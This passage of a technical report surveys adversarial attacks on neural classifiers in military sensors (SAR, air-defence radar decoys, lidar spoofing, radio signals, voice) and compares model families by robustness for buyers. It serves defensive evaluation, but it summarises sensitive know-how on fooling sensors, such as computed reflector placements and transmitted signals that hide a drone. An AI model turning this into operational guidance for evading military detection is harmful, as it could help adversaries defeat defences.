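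This conclusion rests on reasoning, because the team did not test an emitter and recommended a separate specialist study. An emitter of this kind has to track the radar very accurately. Plain noise also tells the defender that somebody is jamming. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) attribute the appeal of attacking the network to its stealth and lower risk of escalation into physical conflict. A convincing false landscape would also be stealthy, and would not require exploiting the network. So the classifier is mainly worth attacking for an adversary who must stay unnoticed and cannot produce a convincing false image.

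### Computed attacks on SAR since 2025

Lemeire and colleagues at Adelaide University also used reflectors, but computed where to put them. Earlier work had assumed that the adversary knew the radar's viewing direction. The owner of a parked vehicle seldom knows this, so the researchers used software to search for one arrangement that would mislead a network from every direction. They modelled how each reflector's echo changes with direction, processed the echoes as a radar would, and added the result to MSTAR's measured images.

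The table gives the average share of correctly classified images that the reflectors caused the network to get wrong.

| Reflectors | Adversary's knowledge of the radar's direction | Images misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 4, arranged at random | None | 7.4% |
| 3, computed | None | 40.7% |
| 4, computed | None | 69.1% |
| 8, computed | None | 82.2% |
| 1, computed | Within 45 degrees | 47.3% |
| 1, computed | Exact | Up to 99.2% |

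The comparison between 7.4% and 69.1% is good evidence that the computation mattered, because both arrangements used four reflectors of the same size and covered every direction. Many of the camera trials had no such control. But the comparison does not show that computing an arrangement beats the best simple method, because Lemeire and colleagues do not report testing reflectors in the middle of the vehicle, where RAND's were effective. They also did not retrain their networks on images with reflectors, the remedy that worked for RAND.

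The 99.2% figure comes from testing the reflector on the same image the software used to compute its position, so it is a poor guide to performance in the field. In every test, any wrong label counted as a success, including labelling one type of tank as another.

In most of these tests, the attacker had a copy of the network. Arrangements computed on one network also worked on others, in one case on 76.9% of images, but success varied widely between pairs of networks. A buyer could therefore benefit from comparing candidate networks under more than one attack.

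The researchers did not test real reflectors with a radar. MSTAR does not record brightness on an absolute scale, so they had to choose how bright a reflector should appear. They left out echoes that bounce between reflector and vehicle, and shadows that would hide a reflector from some directions. Reflectors at some of the computed positions might block a vehicle's hatches or optical sensors, and they may need realigning if the vehicle moves. Lemeire and colleagues write that such attacks on SAR have been demonstrated only in simulation.

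All of MSTAR's images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene, so a network can score well partly by recognising the ground. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) say in *SRAW-Attack* that SAR classifiers tend to rely too much on the background. Networks often exceed 99% accuracy on MSTAR, but a buyer should ask for results with the same vehicles on ground the network has never seen.

A second attack from Fudan University, described in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026), is less physical than the title suggests. It altered pixels in 100 images of ships, with full knowledge of the detector. The detector's mean average precision fell from 97.9% (the paper's text gives 96.7%) to 37.2%. The share of missed ships rose from 4.0% to 41.3%, and false alarms rose from about one in 23 images to one per image.

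Zhang, Qin and Wang's method darkens the area of each ship. They describe how a jamming signal might produce the same effect, but they did not generate one. An error of half a wavelength in the signal's path, a few centimetres for many SAR systems, would strengthen the echo instead of weakening it. Their comparison with earlier patches is also uneven, because they used labels of each ship's position to place their own patch but placed the others at random.

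RAND's claim that reflectors are impractical is now somewhat weaker, because in simulation a few well-placed reflectors can have much more effect than four randomly placed ones. Its claim about emitters stands, because the newer work does not compare a computed attack with a strong emitter. An owner who can borrow an aircraft with SAR could test the reflectors in an afternoon by imaging the same vehicle bare, with a reflector over its middle, and with reflectors in computed positions.

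### Decoy drones

Russia deceives air-defence radars on a large scale without using a classifier to work out the deception. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two types of unarmed drone, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, that fly among armed Shahed and Geran drones. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which sends radar waves back towards their source and makes a small object look larger. The decoy's echo is similar enough to an armed drone's that the defender treats it as a threat.

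Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up 50% of the drones launched, while a Ukrinform report he links to gives a share of about 40%. Suppose 200 drones arrive, half of them decoys, and the defender can shoot down 100. If the defender cannot tell decoys from armed drones, about 50 armed drones get through, whereas a perfect classifier would let the defender stop all 100 armed drones.

According to Maurin, a decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, so it can be cheaper than the decoy it is used against. Cheap interceptors reduce the financial loss from firing at decoys, even if the system gets no better at recognising them.

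These decoys show that an opponent can deceive a defence system, but they are not evidence about neural classifiers. The radar correctly measures a strong echo, and a person given only that echo would have the same difficulty as a network. Maurin, who founded a company that develops decoys, says he is proposing an effect on automated classifiers and has not observed one. He adds that a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to recognise a known decoy.

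A classifier that sorts decoys from armed drones would be valuable, which would also make it a target. Once the defender stops firing at anything labelled "decoy", the opponent gains by making armed drones resemble decoys. The buyer should therefore set separate limits on how many interceptors may be wasted on decoys and how many armed drones may be let through.

### Lidar

A lidar measures distance by sending a laser pulse in a known direction, timing the reflection, and multiplying half that time by the speed of light. A reflection after 200 billionths of a second means something is 30 m away. The lidar repeats this in many directions to build a cloud of points, which a neural network uses to detect vehicles and people by their shapes.

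An adversary with a laser can add false returns to a lidar's data. If a pulse reaches the sensor 67 billionths of a second before the true reflection, the lidar may record a surface 10 m too close. Enough of these points in the right arrangement look like an object. The adversary can also remove returns by sending rapid pulses that disrupt the true ones while the lidar scans a chosen area, so an object there leaves few points or none.

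*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar perception, bases its simulated attacks on what real devices can do. Early devices added 100 to 200 false points, whereas a more recent one can add up to 4,200 in any shape. The benchmark includes false objects that stay in one place, like a parked car projected from the roadside, and false objects that keep pace with the victim's vehicle. Any reasonable classifier will report an object when it receives thousands of well-placed points, because the measurements themselves are false. If a few scattered points are enough, part of the weakness is in the classifier, which accepts too little evidence.

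*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports an outdoor laser attack on the lidar of a real, moving ground vehicle, using a device that can follow and attack moving objects at up to 50 m. The attack targeted the software that works out the vehicle's position by matching each lidar scan to its surroundings. Adding false returns had looked more effective in simulation, but removing real ones did more damage on the actual vehicle. An owner who tests only in simulation could therefore spend the defence budget on protecting against the less damaging attack.

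An attack's range limits how long it can last. A vehicle passing a stationary attacker in a straight line at 50 km/h would be within 50 m for about seven seconds. An attacker in a second vehicle could keep the attack going for longer. A stationary lidar's exposure depends on whether someone nearby can keep a laser pointed at it without being seen.

In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) improved the attack with false returns that change over time. They report higher success rates in real cities and buildings, where earlier methods often failed because a position-finding system has many surfaces to match. They also found that inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, detected the attack because the movement they recorded did not match the movement the lidar data implied.

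These results show that outsiders can falsify the measurements of a moving lidar. They concern errors in position rather than in labels, so they do not measure how often a person or vehicle would escape a lidar classifier. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on autonomous vehicles, missing returns cause a collision only if the attack continues almost without a break and takes effect at close range, the target is moving, and the vehicle relies mainly on its lidar when it combines its sensors.

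Mirrors can produce some of the same effects more cheaply. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how a mirror can redirect the lidar's beam so that a real object disappears or a false one appears. The lidar cannot detect the redirection, and because the attack uses no emitter, a search for hostile lasers would not reveal it.

Unlike a lidar on a vehicle, a lidar on a mast always scans the same background. If the returns from a fence vanish, or a wall suddenly seems closer, the software can raise an alarm without recognising any object. Fog and heavy rain also remove returns, so the owner would have to measure how many false alarms the check causes in bad weather.

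### Radio signals

A radio receiver turns the voltage at its antenna into a series of number pairs, which record the strength and phase of the signal. Some classifiers use these numbers directly and others use a spectrogram. They may identify the type of signal, recognise an individual transmitter from small flaws in its hardware, or detect a drone from its radio link.

An army that intercepts an unknown transmission needs to know its modulation (how it carries information) before it can recover the content. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) describes an adversary who tries to make the modulation harder to identify. If the army's receiver rejects a suspicious signal, the army learns that somebody is sending deceptive transmissions but still does not know the modulation. The adversary has to know the design of the army's modulation classifier,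 perhaps from separate intelligence.

Early attacks on wireless signal classifiers added the perturbation directly to the receiver's data and ignored how a signal changes as it travels through the air. In *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) simulated those changes and found that such attacks then failed. Suppose a classifier gives the wrong answer if one input number rises by 0.1. The adversary transmits a change of 0.1, but the path to the receiver halves it and delays it by half a cycle, which reverses its sign. The number falls by 0.05, moving the input away from the error.

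When Kim and colleagues accounted for the path to the receiver, the attack significantly reduced the classifier's accuracy there but did not fool a receiver elsewhere, which had a different path. They then designed a single perturbation that worked against several receivers at once. A second receiver therefore protects the owner only against an adversary who does not know about it or cannot estimate its path. In most of this work, the perturbation also arrived exactly synchronised with the signal, which is hard to achieve when someone else controls the transmitter.

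*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack with real transmissions. A receiver turned drone signals into spectrograms, and five neural networks searched the spectrograms for each drone's signal. A separate transmitter sent a repeating signal meant to hide one drone model, the DJI Mavic 2 Zoom, while leaving three others detectable. Each range in the table spans the results for the five networks.

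| Distance to receiver | Target missed, no attack | Target missed, under attack | Other drones missed, no attack | Other drones missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4% to 3.9% | 71.5% to 100% | 2.3% to 14.7% | 2.9% to 6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2% to 5.2% | 90.7% to 100% | 1.7% to 9.4% | 3.7% to 16.0% |
| 7 m | 1.3% to 9.6% | 87.5% to 100% | 1.1% to 12.3% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

An operator watching this system would still see the other drones and would have little reason to suspect a fault. Ordinary jamming tends to be easier to notice because it disturbs everything on the band. The hostile signal also had only about a tenth of the average power of the drone's own signal.

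In a digital test, random noise of the same power hardly affected the networks. This suggests that the shape of the signal caused the errors, but Gazit and colleagues did not repeat the comparison over the air. Simple interference is a less likely explanation because the other drones' signals survived.

The attack did not need the weights of the target networks. Gazit and colleagues computed the signal on substitute networks of the same five designs, trained on different recordings from the same collection. In digital tests, the attack was weaker but still effective when the substitutes did not include the target's design. An outsider would also lack recordings from the same receiver, so the tests favour the attacker.

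This success seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' result, since the signal worked without anyone measuring its path. The type of input probably explains part of the difference. A spectrogram discards phase, so a half-cycle delay affects a classifier that uses one less than it affects a network that reads the number pairs directly. Gazit and colleagues also computed their signal to work at any starting time, whereas Kim and colleagues assumed that theirs arrived synchronised. A supplier that cites the older result as reassurance should explain what kind of input its classifier uses.

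The test covered a narrow range of conditions. The drones sat switched on but idle in an office, within 7 m of the antenna, and the target stayed on one channel. The team also adjusted the transmitter so that the hostile signal arrived at the strength used in the digital tests, so the table does not show how the attack weakens with distance. The other drones were attacked only in digital tests, and those results were less uniform. For one of them, the Mavic Pro, two of the five networks kept a precision score of 0.90 or higher (1 is perfect) under attack. An airport should repeat the test outdoors with flying drones before it assumes that its detector is either safe or useless.

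Work on recognising individual transmitters is moving in the same direction. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) used a real receiver and ten commercial transmitters, and examined the effects of timing and of a different substitute network. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) considers an impostor who records a trusted device and imitates it without access to the victim's receiver or classifier. It tests both signals sent over the air and signals fed straight into the classifier, and notes that most earlier studies tested only the second kind. Anyone using such a classifier to admit friendly radios to a network should check which kind of test the supplier's figures come from.

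### Voices

A system that monitors intercepted speech may use one neural network to identify the speaker and another to transcribe the words. In the scenario that Zhang and colleagues studied at RAND, the adversary is the speaker, who can alter the recording before transmitting it and does not have to add sound to someone else's signal. The alteration only has to leave the words clear to the intended listener.

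Zhang and colleagues changed Mandarin recordings of 100 speakers in four ways, then measured how often a publicly available network named the right speaker.

| Change to the recording | Speaker identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Reduced sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering a recording's sampling rate, the number of measurements per second, discards detail. A reduction too small for a listener to notice harmed identification significantly. An adversary can do this without any knowledge of the network. Bad equipment or a poor connection can cause similar changes by accident, so identification could also become unreliable without an attack.

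The table's comparison puts the computed attack at a disadvantage, because RAND used it against a network that identifies speakers, while it was designed to make a transcription network write the wrong words. It was very effective in that intended role. The researchers altered a recording of "we plan on retreating" so that a transcription system wrote "continue forward", although the clip sounded the same to a listener. An attack computed against the speaker network might have reduced accuracy far below 70%, so the table does not show that static and low sampling rates are generally more effective than computed attacks.

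FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack designed for speaker recognition, needs only the model's answers to queries. It succeeded in 70% to 100% of tests in which a loudspeaker played the audio to a microphone. Zhang and colleagues caution that such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

They also sent clips over a real radio link. The received sound had too much static for automatic transcription, with or without the computed attack. An adversary doesn't need to attack a transcription system that already fails over a normal radio link, so the owner should first measure its performance on untouched signals from the real equipment.

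Crude changes are easier to detect than computed ones. When Zhang and colleagues plotted statistical features of the recordings, those with lower volume, static or a reduced sampling rate formed separate groups, while the computed attack was much harder to distinguish from normal speech. A monitoring system could flag the crude changes if its owner had a large collection of normal signals for comparison, but it would not identify the speaker.

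For the sampling rate, the suggested options are to train on many rates or to convert every recording to the lowest common rate before identification. Conversion is simple, but it discards detail from recordings made at higher rates and may reduce accuracy on them. The system's owner can measure any loss of accuracy on existing recordings in a day or two, so this is a sensible first test.

### Comparing the evidence

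The table lists the strongest evidence for each sensor from the work discussed here.

| Sensor | Means of access | Strongest evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Reflectors near the target; emitters that track the radar | Simulated reflectors on measured images: Lemeire and colleagues fooled a network on 69.1% of images with computed positions and 7.4% with random ones | No physical demonstration; no test of retraining against computed positions |
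| Air-defence radar | Decoys with reflecting lenses | Use in combat, reported by Maurin | Deceives the defence system; no measured effect on a neural classifier |
| Lidar | Lasers that add or remove returns; mirrors | Outdoor test on a real vehicle in *SLAMSpoof* | Affects position-finding; gives no rate for hiding an object from a classifier |
| Radio | A transmitter near the target or receiver; changes to the adversary's own signal | Real transmissions: Gazit and colleagues raised missed detections to between 71.5% and 100% | Idle drones indoors, within 7 m; no comparison with noise over the air |
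| Voice | Changes to speech before transmission; sound played near a microphone | Altered recordings: Zhang and colleagues reduced identification from 82% to 32% with a lower sampling rate | Computed attack designed for a different task; no comparison over a working radio link |

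## Choosing the statistical model

Nearly all the computed attacks described so far targeted neural networks. Bassett and colleagues concluded from their underwater simulation that neural networks are ill-suited to uses where a skilled adversary can manipulate the inputs and a wrong answer has severe consequences. They want designers of autonomous sensors to consider this when choosing a model. However, they tested no other kind of model, and simple models can be fragile too. A designer can use two quantities to compare models before running any attack.

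### The score gap and the slope

Let g be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up on some input. Suppose that the gap can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. A change of size d then closes the gap by at most L × d, so the answer cannot flip while L × d is smaller than g. It follows that

- no change smaller than g/L alters the answer.

L, called the Lipschitz constant, is the steepest slope of the gap anywhere. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses this relation to calculate a size below which no change to the input can alter the network's classification. The calculation takes little computation, even for large networks.

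For the weighted sum discussed earlier, with 10,000 inputs and weights of ±0.01, L is 100, because the score moves by 100 if every input moves by one unit in its worst direction. If the score is 1 above the threshold, g is 1 and g/L is 0.01, the same limit per input as before.

For a weighted sum, the rule is exact. A network is steeper in some places than in others, and L has to cover the steepest, so the smallest change that fools it may be much larger than g/L. But *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that L alone cannot guarantee more than g/L.

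Suppliers may quote L for the scores instead of the gap. The gap can close faster than either score moves, since one can fall while the other rises. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that the buyer then has to divide g/L by a further 2 if the supplier measures changes in the scores by the largest single component, or by √2 if the supplier uses straight-line distance (the square root of the summed squares).

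The gap g has to be judged against the slope L. Multiplying all the scores by ten makes both g and L ten times as large, so the model is no harder to fool. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary network had a gap of 10.2, but changing the photograph by about 0.07 in straight-line distance closed it. A second network, built so that its scores have an L of 1, was guaranteed to keep its answer for any change smaller than about 0.24. By the formula, its gap must have been about 0.24 × √2 = 0.34, a thirtieth of the ordinary network's.

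Even the better of these figures is a very small change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.24 spread evenly over the picture's 3,072 numbers changes each by about one step on a 256-level brightness scale. A sticker that turns a 5-by-5-pixel square from black to white makes a change of √75, or about 8.7, so the guarantee offers no protection against it, though it is useful against faint noise.

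A buyer should therefore ask for g/L to be converted into a quantity an adversary can control, such as the amount of sound emitted. If one unit of emitted sound changes the classifier's input by at most H units, the adversary has to emit at least g/(L × H) units of sound. Without an estimate of H, the buyer cannot convert a guarantee about pixels or spectrogram cells into a figure for the threat statement.

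### Why accuracy reveals neither

The gap grows when the sensor measures something that differs between the classes, or when it records for longer and collects less noise. Designers can also enlarge it in training by penalising answers that are only narrowly correct. The slope falls when the weights are smaller or when fewer inputs can push the score in the same direction. In a chain of layers, the overall L is at most the product of the layers' values. Twenty layers that each amplify a change by up to 1.5 could together amplify it about 3,300 times, while twenty layers limited to 1 cannot amplify it. The product often greatly overestimates L, but it shows how depth can make a network steep.

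Accuracy measures how often a model ranks the correct class first, but not the margin by which that class wins or the slope of the model's scores. Sutton and colleagues trained two-class networks that were correct on 99.4% of clothing pictures and 98.5% of traffic signs. Their simple attack flipped the answers on 53% of the clothing pictures and 77% of the signs, although a buyer might have taken the two accuracies as equivalent.

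The g/L rule measures how stable a label is, but not whether it is correct. A model that confidently labels a truck as a bush may have a large g/L, in which case small changes to the image cannot correct the label.

### A rule that finds the strongest frequency

For the underwater tone task, a much simpler detector could measure the strength of each frequency in the one-second recording and report a submarine if the strongest is 400 Hz or lower. The comparison below is an untested illustration.

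To hide the submarine from the rule, the interferer has to produce a tone above 400 Hz that reaches the detector stronger than the submarine's tone. In the simulation, the interferer was 71 m from the detector and the submarine 79 m, so the two sounds weaken by similar amounts. If the submarine's tone has an amplitude of 1, the interferer would therefore need an amplitude of roughly 1. In the published example with a 260 Hz tone, an amplitude of about 0.1 was enough to fool the network. The rule thus raises the required amplitude about ten times and, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude, the required power about a hundred times.

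An adversary who knows the exact timing of the submarine's tone could do somewhat better by cancelling half of the tone and adding a false one just over half as strong as the original. The interfering signal would need about half the submarine's power, which is still about fifty times the published figure.

Anyone with a loud enough speaker can defeat the rule. The adversary needs a rough idea of how much sound is lost in the water, but does not need a copy of a network or any knowledge of the noise. With this rule, the owner faces a loud attack that takes no expertise instead of a quiet one that does. This makes the owner safer if somebody will notice an unexplained tone as loud as a submarine, but less safe if nobody is listening.

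A different rule would prevent this attack but allow another. If the detector reports a submarine whenever any tone at or below 400 Hz exceeds a set strength, a false tone at a higher frequency no longer hides the submarine, and the adversary has to cancel the real tone. But a cheap speaker playing a low tone now causes a false alarm every time. Which rule is better depends on whether a missed submarine or a false alarm does more harm.

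Both rules also need a long enough stretch of sound. The study's spectrograms used windows of 64 samples, recorded at 6,000 samples a second. Windows that short can separate two frequencies only if they are at least about 6,000/64 = 94 Hz apart, but the tones in the study were spaced at 10 Hz. Software can locate one clean tone more finely than 94 Hz, but two tones at 380 and 430 Hz would blur together. The full one-second recording resolves differences of about 1 Hz, so it should be used instead of the spectrogram.

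The main limit of this idea is that real ships do not emit pure tones and harmless ones also make sounds below 400 Hz, so no single cut-off would separate them from submarines. The illustration therefore shows only that the fragility in this study came from the networks rather than the task, which was simple enough to do by ear with a tuning fork.

### How other families of model fare

Simpler learned models have done badly under attack. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes attacks on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. After only 800 queries to each, the attacks caused wrong answers on 96.2% of inputs to Amazon's classifier and 88.9% of inputs to Google's. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum for each class.

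The same paper compared five families of model on handwritten digits: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support-vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour models. A linear support-vector machine classifies with a weighted sum, and training places its decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels, and a nearest-neighbour model assigns the label of the most similar training examples. Papernot and colleagues computed perturbations on each model and tested them on all the others.

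Ten years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared neural networks with kernel machines. A kernel machine measures how similar an input is to each training example and adds up the weighted similarities. The table compares the two studies.

| Family | Papernot and colleagues, digits | Yadav and colleagues, small images and tabular data |
|---|---|---|
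| Logistic regression | Over 94% of perturbations transferred between two such models | Not tested in its plain linear form |
| Linear support-vector machine | Wrong on 91.4% of perturbations computed for logistic regression | Not tested |
| Decision tree | Wrong on 47.2% to 89.3%, depending on the source model | Not tested |
| Nearest neighbours | Fairly resistant to perturbations from other families | Not tested |
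| Kernel machine | Not tested | Up to 40 percentage points more accurate under attack than ordinary networks with many classes, and up to 70 points with two |
| Neural network | Wrong on 0.8% to 38.3%, the lowest range | Less robust than kernel machines unless trained against attacks |

The neural network did best in the first study and worst in the second, probably in large part because the second used a stronger attack. Papernot and colleagues used a one-step attack, which fooled the network on at most 38.3% of digits even when they computed the perturbations on the network itself. Yadav and colleagues used a repeated-step attack that adjusts its own step size. The first study's ranking is therefore no reason to prefer a neural network today, but its finding that simple models are vulnerable still holds, because a stronger attack would have fooled them more often.

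Decision trees are easy to read, but they were the easiest models to fool in the 2016 study. The attack on the tree changed the image by an average of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the others. A tree offers no assurance under the g/L rule because its answer jumps when a pixel crosses a threshold, so no finite L exists. A pixel that happens to lie next to its threshold needs hardly any change to cross it.

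The tree's score is flat away from the thresholds, so an attack that follows the slope cannot tell how to change the input. Such a model can look robust in a test without being so. *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, a 2016 review by Papernot, McDaniel and two co-authors, explains this problem. A perturbation computed on a smooth substitute model can still fool the tree. Buyers should expect a supplier of tree-based models to have run this attack.

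A nearest-neighbour model has a guarantee that needs no training. Suppose an input lies at distance 10 from the nearest truck in the training set and 12 from the nearest car. A change of size d can reduce the distance to the car by at most d and increase the distance to the truck by at most d, so the model still classifies the input as a truck after any change smaller than (12 − 10)/2 = 1. This is the g/L rule again, with g = 2 and L = 2. In raw pixels, however, the distances to the two classes are often nearly equal, because most of the distance comes from lighting and background.

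### Kernel machines in more detail

Among the alternatives to neural networks, kernel machines have the most favourable evidence. Yadav and colleagues compared them with fully connected networks and two kinds of convolutional network on five datasets of small images and three of tabular data. On Fashion MNIST, the kernel machines were about as accurate as the networks on unaltered pictures. For 388 of those pictures that every model had classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change that would fool each model. The median change needed to fool one kernel machine, which had not been trained against attacks, was larger than that for a fully connected network that had.

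A plausible reason is that, with the common Gaussian kernel, similarity fades smoothly with distance, and its slope never exceeds 0.61 divided by the kernel's width. A wide kernel with moderate weights therefore keeps L small. Yadav and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

The advantage depends on the settings. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang in which kernel machines with linear and Gaussian kernels were not robust, but their own Gaussian models did well "with proper tuning". They also tested a version that learns which combinations of inputs matter. It kept most of the robustness but could lose some as the learning continued. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory that models become fragile by picking up faint patterns, though one experiment is not enough to confirm it.

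The figures of 40 and 70 points are maxima, and the match with specially trained networks did not hold on every dataset. All the images were tiny compared with a sensor's, and the attacker altered the data directly. A kernel machine also compares each input with its stored training examples, which is slow when there are many. Anyone who captures the sensor gets those examples along with the model, as they would with a nearest-neighbour classifier. An approximation called random features avoids the slow comparison, and Yadav and colleagues found that it generally became more robust with more features.

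Changing the model family does not stop perturbations from transferring either. In the 2016 study, a majority vote of all five models still gave the wrong answer on 44.1% of perturbations computed for the logistic regression alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) reports from earlier work that perturbations meant to cause any error transfer easily, while those meant to produce a particular wrong label rarely produce that label in another model. Using a model unfamiliar to the adversary may therefore do more to stop a truck from being classified as an ambulance than to stop it from going unrecognised.

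### Templates and physical features

Neither study tested template matching, in which the sensor compares its input with a stored picture or sound of each target, but the method's robustness is simple to calculate. If the templates have equal strength and the input matches one of them exactly, no change smaller than half the distance between the two nearest templates can alter the classification. The guarantee is therefore stronger when the templates are more distinct. The method's usual problem is ordinary variation in how targets appear. A template of a truck seen from the side does not match the same truck seen from the front, so the owner needs many templates, and the more there are, the closer the nearest two become, which weakens the guarantee.

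A hand-built feature is a quantity that an engineer chooses in advance, such as the speed of a radar target or the length of a vehicle. It can reduce exposure if the adversary has to give something up to change it. For example, a drone has to fly slowly to look slow to a radar. The feature offers no such protection if the adversary can change it without any sacrifice. The 2016 *SoK* describes an attack on a detector of malicious PDF files in which the attackers added content that the detector counted but PDF viewers ignored, so the file passed as clean and did the same harm as before.

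Feng and colleagues' result for compact summaries of ship sounds is only weak evidence that such features protect a neural network. A model with few inputs may be just as fragile as one with many, but ordinary noise tests have a fair chance of revealing the weakness, whichever features the engineer picks. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and a tester makes random changes up to twice as large as the smallest change that would cross it. With 20 inputs, about 15 of 2,000 random changes would cross the boundary. With 150,528 inputs, the tester could continue for the lifetime of the universe without seeing one cross.

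### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Engineers often treat accuracy and robustness as competing goals. The 2016 *SoK* calls this a false dichotomy, because a classifier that is right on every possible input leaves an adversary nothing to exploit. The argument is correct but proves little about real classifiers, which are never right on every input.

A geometric argument gives a better reason to doubt that the two must conflict. If every truck the sensor can see differs from every car by a distance of at least 2r, then a classifier that scores each input by its distance to the nearest car minus its distance to the nearest truck makes no mistakes and withstands any change smaller than r. Brau and colleagues report proofs that certain networks with L limited to 1 can approximate any single score that obeys the limit, so the limit alone does not rule out such a classifier.

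It is difficult to find a model that resists manipulation when data is limited. The 2016 review argues that a family of models needs more capacity to resist manipulation, and that a family with more capacity needs more examples to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the data. With a fixed dataset, the designer has to give up some accuracy or some resistance. The need for capacity contradicts the common advice that the simplest model is the safest, because a linear model cannot follow a curved boundary and an adversary can look for inputs where the two differ.

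The review also proves a lower limit on average loss under attack. Suppose the best model in a family has an average loss of 2% on ordinary inputs, and an attack adds at least 30 percentage points to the loss of every model in the family. If attacks make up a tenth of the cases, no model in that family can have an average loss below 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 5%. Tuning within the family cannot get below this limit, but a richer family might. The theorem assumes that such an attack exists and does not estimate how often real adversaries can mount one.

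Measurements support the view that data are the bottleneck. Brau and colleagues cite a finding on CIFAR-10 that doubling the training set added about 5% to the share of pictures that a network could classify correctly with a guarantee. Doubling the data is feasible for holiday photographs but not for someone with forty recordings of a foreign submarine. Brau and colleagues also describe a training setting that lets a network withstand larger changes but lowers its ordinary accuracy further, so in current practice designers have to trade robustness against accuracy.

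For some sensors, the classes also overlap. At long range, a truck and a bus may fill the same five pixels. No model can then be both accurate and robust, whatever data it is trained on, so improving the lens would help more than improving the classifier.

### Models that may decline to answer

A classifier can decline to choose a class. Brau and colleagues describe one such design, GloRo, which adds an extra class meaning "no answer". The designer picks a change size ε that the sensor should withstand, and the model declines whenever its gap is too small to guarantee the answer against a change of that size. For straight-line distance, that means a gap below √2 × L × ε. The constrained network in the example above, with L = 1 and a gap of 0.34, would answer at ε = 0.1, which requires a gap of 0.14, but decline at ε = 0.25, which requires 0.35.

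This is more reliable than declining to answer when the model's confidence score is low, because attacks can produce wrong answers with very high confidence. But it does not detect attacks. An adversary who makes a change larger than ε can move an input so far past the boundary that the wrong class leads by a wide gap and the model still answers. Adding a class for meaningless inputs fails for a similar reason, and the 2016 *SoK* reports that it does not stop adversarial examples.

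*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes a method meant to flag attacks on classifiers already in use. The defender never sees the clean version of an altered input, so the method perturbs each input and uses the result as a stand-in for the clean one. An owner could add such a check without replacing the model, but should test it against an adversary who knows about it.

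Someone has to handle the inputs that the model declines to classify. At the ammunition depot, a guard can check the pictures, of which there would be 20 a day if the model declined 5% of 400 daily detections. An air-defence battery has no time for this, so declining means holding fire, which counts as a miss if the target was real. A weapon seeker that declines needs a safe default, such as steering away or disarming. An adversary can also make the model decline more inputs to overload the guards. The buyer should therefore set a limit on the share of inputs the model declines under attack as well as on ordinary days.

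### Large pretrained vision models

Builders increasingly start from a large vision model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of pictures. The argument about capacity and data gives some reason to hope that these models resist manipulation better, but the comparisons above do not test this and provide little evidence either way about current models. The largest convolutional network in Yadav and colleagues' study is small by current standards. The pretrained networks that Sutton and colleagues fooled, ResNet50 and VGG19, are old designs that classified only 71% and 67% of the test photographs correctly.

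Many newer models are transformers, and the g/L rule is hard to apply to their attention layers. These layers multiply parts of the input together, so their slope grows with the size of the input values and no finite L covers all possible inputs. A finite L does exist for pixel values, which stay within a fixed range, but it may be too large to be useful. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer that anyone has certified against changes as large as those that convolutional networks can withstand.

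The public availability of pretrained networks is a more immediate concern. Retraining only the final layers of a published network, as Bassett and colleagues did, is standard practice, so an adversary who guesses which network the builder started from can download most of the sensor's weights. A builder who chooses such a model should assume in the threat statement that the adversary has a close copy.

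### A procedure for choosing

1. *Look for a physical quantity that answers the question.* The owner should write down what separates a target from everything else, such as its speed, its weight on the ground or a known tone, and try a plain threshold on existing recordings. If the threshold meets the required rates of misses and false alarms, the sensor does not need a learned classifier. The owner can then spend the test budget on crude deception, which is what will defeat a threshold.

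2. *If one quantity is not enough, try a few.* Ten or twenty physical features and a small, smooth model, such as a kernel machine, may be enough for a task with two or three classes. The designer should strike out any feature that an adversary can alter for free. A decision tree is a poor choice here despite its clarity, unless someone has measured how close ordinary inputs lie to its thresholds.

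3. *Use raw images or spectrograms only when the task requires them.* Telling twenty types of vehicle apart from any angle probably does. The owner should then train at least two families on the same data and compare them on ordinary inputs and at several sizes of attack, since the ranking can change with the size. The tests should include attacks that do not follow the slope and attacks computed on a substitute.

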